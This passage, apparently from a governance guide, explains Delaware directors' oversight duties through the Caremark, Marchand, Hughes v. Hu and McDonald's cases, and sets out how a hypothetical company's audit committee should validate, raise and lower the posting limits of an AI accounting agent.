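Management can't conclude that its controls are effective if a material weakness exists at the end of the financial year. A fault repaired in February need not affect that conclusion if the repaired control runs long enough to be tested, but a repair in late December might leave too little time. Under the PCAOB's standard, ineffective oversight by the audit committee is a sign of a material weakness, so a committee's failure to ask about the agent could count as evidence of one.

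### The directors' duty to have a reporting system

Many US listed companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty of oversight that courts developed from a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf if the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored what it showed. Plaintiffs have to prove bad faith, so a poor decision or an overlooked error is not enough. The judge in the Caremark case called this kind of claim possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

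Some claims do get past the first stage. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim by shareholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell proceed after contaminated products killed three people. Blue Bell had safety procedures, and its managers had received warnings, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety.

*Hughes v. Hu* (2020) is closer to Northmere's situation. Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric vehicle parts, disclosed weaknesses in its financial controls and later had to restate three years of accounts. The court let the case against the directors proceed even though the company had an audit committee, because the alleged facts supported an inference that the committee had met only sporadically, spent too little time on its work and knowingly let the problems continue.

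Neither ruling decided that the directors were liable, and neither involved AI. Delaware courts are reluctant to hold directors responsible for ordinary business risks. If Northmere bought an AI agent that performed poorly, its shareholders would have little chance of winning a lawsuit against the directors. Federal law requires the company's books to be accurate, however. Shareholders would have a stronger case if the agent made false entries in them and the committee's minutes showed that directors had read about repeated breaches and done nothing.

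The minutes should therefore record what the committee asked about the February breach, what management promised to do and when the committee will check that it was done. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers, like directors, have oversight duties, so Northmere's chief financial officer would be taking a personal risk if she left a serious breach out of the report.

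### Raising and lowering limits

The report ends with a request to raise the per-item limit to $40,000. Of the 320 large entries in the quarter, 240 were between $25,000 and $40,000, averaging $30,000. Each approval takes six minutes, so the higher limit would save 24 hours of approvals a quarter.

It would also let the agent post another $7.2 million by itself, for a total of $44.0 million. A rule that was wrong all quarter could then mispost $4.4 million instead of $3.68 million. With the current schedule of checks, the largest unchecked total would rise from about $1.7 million to about $2.0 million, leaving little room below the $2.25 million limit.

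The validation doesn't cover entries of that size. The controller has approved hundreds of them, but those approvals don't count as a test because she saw the agent's figure before deciding. Two accountants would have to work out the correct entries separately, which would take 40 hours for all 240. If they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for that range would be about 1.25 percent. The time saved would exceed the time spent on the first test in less than two quarters, although later validations would have to cover the larger entries too.

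Before supporting a higher limit, the committee should see four things:

- a test of entries in the new range, with the pass mark set beforehand
- an error rate for the current range that is clearly within tolerance
- a repaired and tested control for every recent breach
- a new calculation of the cumulative limits and the hours needed for checks

Northmere has only the last of these. It hasn't tested the larger entries or settled the 1 percent question, and internal audit still has to check the payment system. The committee should refuse the request for now and tell the chief financial officer exactly what would change its decision.

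When the chief financial officer returns with evidence for the new limit, the validator should state in writing whether the evidence supports it. The audit committee then makes a recommendation, and the full board decides. If the chief financial officer is also a director, she shouldn't vote on the limit. Uniqus Consultech similarly argues that project teams should not be able to loosen the limits on an agent's authority on their own.

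The controller can still lower a limit on suspicion, without such evidence. Northmere also requires a reduction in some cases, such as when the same cause produces two breaches within a year.

The people who lowered a limit may be under pressure to restore it before anyone has solved the problem. At Northmere, the chief financial officer can restore a working limit, up to the board's maximum, only after the validator agrees that the cause has been fixed. If the controller cut the freight limit to $5,000 because a carrier had redesigned its invoices, the limit would stay at $5,000 until the agent passed a test on the new design.
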